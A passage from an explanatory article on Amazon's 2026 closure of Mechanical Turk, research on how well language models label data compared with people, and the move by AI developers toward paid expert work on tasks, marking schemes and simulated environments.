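In July 2026 Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would stop accepting new customers at the end of the month, and told existing users that they would "not be impacted by this change". On 25 August it put up a banner announcing that the site would close permanently on 30 September.

Kauffman (2026) reports in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that only some workers and clients saw the banner. Kauffman once worked on the site full-time and later became an organiser with Turkopticon. Most workers Kauffman came across had heard the news from one another. Amazon's email followed on 27 August, 34 days before the closure.

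Amazon (2026) gave clients until 30 October to accept or reject finished work, and treated any work not reviewed by then as accepted. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) notes that Amazon did not name a replacement for the site. For some workers, the closure meant losing their main income. Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organiser, started on the site during maternity leave in 2008 and moved to it full-time in 2012, after losing her job, so that she could care for her son. She said that some people were still working there more or less full-time, The Next Web reports.

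Amazon's only explanation was that it had made "an assessment". Others have suggested that it lost out to competitors, that its workers' answers had become unreliable, or that AI models had made it unnecessary.

Pawloski blames competition and neglect. She said that Amazon had put fewer resources into the site while rivals arrived, and that many workers had moved to those rivals. An anonymous user on the Hacker News forum, who claimed to have been the site's largest client for ten years, wrote that the manager in charge had moved to another Amazon service two or three years earlier and left almost nobody running the site. This fits Pawloski's account but can't be verified.

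There is also some evidence that answers are unreliable. In Xu and Malkin's small test, 84 per cent of the site's participants seemed to be using AI. Another Hacker News user had recently paid $10 for labels on pictures of handwritten digits and found them barely better than guesses. This is a single anecdote, but the task was so easy that honest workers should have labelled nearly every picture correctly.

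Better models explain why clients might stop buying simple labels, but they can't be the whole explanation. Many of the site's clients were running surveys, and a researcher who wants to know what people think can't ask a chatbot instead. Prolific sells the same kind of survey work, has to deal with the same chatbots and is still in business. It also had far fewer suspected AI users than Amazon's site in Xu and Malkin's test. Amazon's neglect probably mattered a great deal, though better models gave the company less reason to rescue the site. Figures on how many tasks clients posted each year would help settle this, but Amazon has not published them.

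### How a model can do a labeller's work

The simplest method is to give a model the instructions that a labeller would get. In the earlier example of a news site with 100,000 comments, the model would read each comment and answer "abusive" or "acceptable". The site would not need to train its own model first.

A model can also judge other models' answers. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to check whether most of another model's answers to maths problems were correct. Master's students, paid €16 an hour, marked a test set of 1,000 by comparing each with a reference answer. They agreed with GPT-4o mini on 91 to 95 per cent of answers, depending on the set of problems. When the researchers repeated the work with a second model's answers, GPT-4o mini did all the marking.

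Maths is relatively easy for a model to judge because each problem has a correct answer. For an essay or a legal memo, the model needs a marking scheme.

Models can also write training examples. A developer can use one model to write thousands of questions and answers, discard those that fail a check, and train another model on the rest. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote such example answers by hand.

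These methods reduce the human work a developer needs for each label. Ten thousand ratings used to take 10,000 human decisions. Now a lawyer can write a marking scheme in a few hours, and an AI system can apply it to produce the same number of ratings, with some checking.

### Where model labels match people's

*ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) is the best-known early comparison. ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers labelled tweets and news articles, 6,183 in all, by features such as topic or relevance to a given subject. ChatGPT was given no examples, yet it was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the workers. Each of its labels cost less than 0.3 cents, about a thirtieth of the price of a worker's label. At that price, the news site could label all its comments for under $300 instead of $19,800.

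Gilardi and colleagues counted a label as accurate if it matched the labels of trained research assistants, so their test could not show ChatGPT to be more accurate than the assistants. ChatGPT's labels were also more consistent than those of the crowd workers or the assistants, but this meant that it gave the same answers when asked twice, which a model can do even when the answers are wrong.

Newer models can match trained people on some tasks. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 14 labelling tasks from published political science studies, such as deciding whether a text was about gun control. The three, all Harvard doctoral students, each labelled 100 texts per task without discussing them. Thirteen models labelled the same texts using the same instructions.

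In the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average agreement was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven tasks, the students agreed with each other at 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. The researchers also recruited 165 American crowdworkers to label 20 texts each. The crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the models did.

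Much of the disagreement came from the texts and instructions. In the first group of tasks, the models matched the third student 89 per cent of the time when the other two students gave a text the same label, and 66 per cent of the time when those two differed. Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the instructions for one task, which raised the students' agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also improved, though two small ones did worse with the longer instructions.

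The students had no training or pilot for these tasks, so a better-prepared team would probably have agreed more. GPT-5.5 also helped to write the instructions, which may have suited the models. Since all the tasks were to sort texts into two categories, the results don't show that a model can outline a pedestrian as well as a person can.

### Where they fall short

Models have done worse on subjective tasks. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* compared the labels that GPT-4 and Meta's Llama gave to a set of quotations with the majority view of five crowdworkers, using 20 possible labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 on F1, a measure that equals 1 when a model finds every correct label and adds no wrong ones. Both models are now old, but *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of language that expresses an opinion, still concluded that models are no "panacea". It recommends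 testing, for every new task, whether a model does better than trained non-experts.

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that small changes in a prompt's wording could change a model's labels, and that models tended to miss the context in sarcasm and hate speech. Overall, the evidence suggests that chatbots are sometimes reliable at labelling text, which is also the answer given in the title of Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues' *Are chatbots reliable text annotators? Sometimes* (2025).

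A client that wants to know which remarks a particular group finds offensive can check a model's guesses only by asking members of that group. Developers also need human labels to measure how good a model is. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) tested models against labels from qualified experts, which somebody had to pay for. The human labels should be independent of the model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that models scored considerably higher when the people supplying the correct answers had first seen an AI's suggestions.

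Nakamura and colleagues suggest having several models label every text while people concentrate on the texts where the models disagree. People should also label a random sample, partly because models can all make the same mistake.

Suppose three models disagree on 10,000 of the news site's 100,000 comments, and the site pays people to label only those. The labellers' total pay falls from $16,500 to $1,650. These comments are also the hardest. If each takes 30 seconds instead of 15, a labeller who still gets 5 cents a comment earns $6 an hour instead of $12. Partial automation can therefore reduce the number of tasks and, unless clients raise the price per label, hourly pay as well.

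### Teaching models to do professional work

In September 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI dismissed about 500 people, roughly a third of its labelling team, according to Business Insider. Most were generalists, and the company said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. The labelling team was in-house, so the work was not simply moving from one supplier to a cheaper one.

AI developers use specialists to write problems that current models get wrong, because a model learns little from problems it can already solve. Specialists also write marking schemes and help to build simulated workplaces, which developers call environments. An environment might be a copy of an accounting program, filled with invented invoices, in which a model has to find a payment that doesn't match. The model tries many times, a checker tests whether each attempt succeeded, and training makes the successful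 approaches more likely. Developers need an accountant to make the task realistic and to define success.

Mercor bought Deeptune in 2026 for this kind of work. Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

Chinese developers' demand has also shifted from labels to tasks, environments and checkers, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. People in the industry told the article's reporters that a record of one user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete recording of a piece of office work for around 10,000 yuan.

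Buyers have become stricter as prices have risen. Some now test whether the data they buy improves their model, and they blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. Expert-made tests can be faulty too. OpenAI stopped using a well-known set of programming problems after an audit found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 it examined. Finding and correcting such faults creates more work for experts.

### Training a replacement

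In July 2026 Mercor was advertising for financial advisers at $90 to $150 an hour. The job was to check how a model builds a portfolio, assesses a client's appetite for risk and plans withdrawals in retirement, according to InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026). Advisers sell much the same services to their own clients. Katya, the former journalist, found the idea of training a model to do her old job depressing but needed the money, 凤凰网 reports.

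If training a model to give advice succeeds, it could reduce demand both for advisers and for people to train the model. A marking scheme stops being useful for training once a model regularly gets full marks, but the model can keep using what it learned for years.

An adviser who foresees this still has little reason to refuse. She would earn $15,000 for 100 hours at the top rate. If she turned the work down, Mercor could hire somebody else and the model would probably be just as good. She gets the pay, while any loss of work is spread across the whole profession, including people who never trained a model. Because developers need only a small fraction of most professions, only a large group acting together could change the outcome.

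Whether the training will succeed to that extent is less certain. Sara Kubik, a lawyer who works for Mercor on the side, said the job had "taught me the limitations of AI", according to Futurism. A model that drafts retirement plans well might also let each adviser serve more clients at a lower price, and more people might then pay for advice. Whether the number of advisers falls depends on how much demand grows, which the job advertisements cannot show.

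Foody, Mercor's chief executive, argues that demand for expertise will grow as models improve. In his view, models have to be trained both to do a task and to do it the way a particular company does. Teaching them company-specific methods could provide work for a long time, because every company has its own systems and policies and keeps changing them. But a company's own staff may be better able to supply that knowledge than Mercor's contractors.

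Mercor also reports, in *A benchmark map of the US economy*, that only 208 of 923 American occupations have a task covered by at least five questions in public AI tests. That leaves many tests to write, though there may be no one willing to pay for them. Models may already be able to do some of the other occupations' work, since a model can learn a skill that no public test measures.

Mercor has told investors that by 2028 it expects to earn more from AI start-ups and large businesses than from developers of AI models. 茄子 reports, from a financial document, that the company expects the developers' share of its revenue to fall from about 91 per cent in the first half of 2026 to below a third by 2030. Mercor made these forecasts for people it wants money from. They also show that it does not want to depend on a few developers, which could buy less or do the work themselves. Simulated environments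 are another risk to the business, because some researchers think they could replace human feedback in certain cases.

### Fewer tasks, fewer labellers or less spending?

People who say AI is replacing labellers may mean that there are fewer simple tasks, that fewer people do the work, or that companies spend less on human data. The evidence differs for each claim.

The case that AI systems are replacing data labellers is strongest for simple tasks, at least those that involve sorting text. Models do many of these about as well as people and far more cheaply, and both Amazon and xAI have cut back on general labelling. But nobody publishes a count of the tasks available across the market. Clients may also respond to lower prices by labelling more. If each of the three models costs 0.3 cents a comment, the news site could label nearly seven times as many comments for its original $19,800. Its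 labellers would then earn about $11,300 in total, still almost a third less than before.

Some simple work is also new. Uber drivers record speech and DoorDash couriers film household chores because developers want data they don't yet have. The better-paid platforms also still recruit generalists. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) quotes a November 2026 invitation from Mercor to join a network of generalists who write prompts and reference answers and grade models' output.

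No one knows whether there are fewer labellers than before. Amazon has not said how many people were still working on Mechanical Turk when it closed, and some of them have probably moved to other platforms. The 500 dismissals at xAI are a definite loss of jobs, but Mercor alone has about 30,000 contractors at work. Even a reliable headcount would not show the lost hours of people who still have an account but get half the work they used to.

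Spending on human data appears to be growing. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70 per cent more than a year earlier, according to 茄子. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year to win more of this business, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Some of Mercor's growth may have come from clients who left Scale AI after Meta bought nearly half of it, but there is no sign in these figures that spending on human data is falling.

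Spending on labelling can rise while the hours of work fall sharply. A million dollars in wages pays for 500,000 hours at $2 an hour but only about 11,000 hours at $90. If total wages rose tenfold and all the work moved from the lower rate to the higher one, hours would still fall by more than three quarters. Most people who lost work could not take the new jobs, because even ten years of outlining pedestrians in images does not qualify someone to assess a model's tax advice.

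Labellers may also get a smaller share of what clients spend. Mercor's gross margin, the part of its revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecasts 46 per cent next year and 56 per cent in 2030. On that forecast, contractors would receive at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2030, down from about 67 cents now. Mercor's revenue would have to grow by about half to keep their total pay the same.
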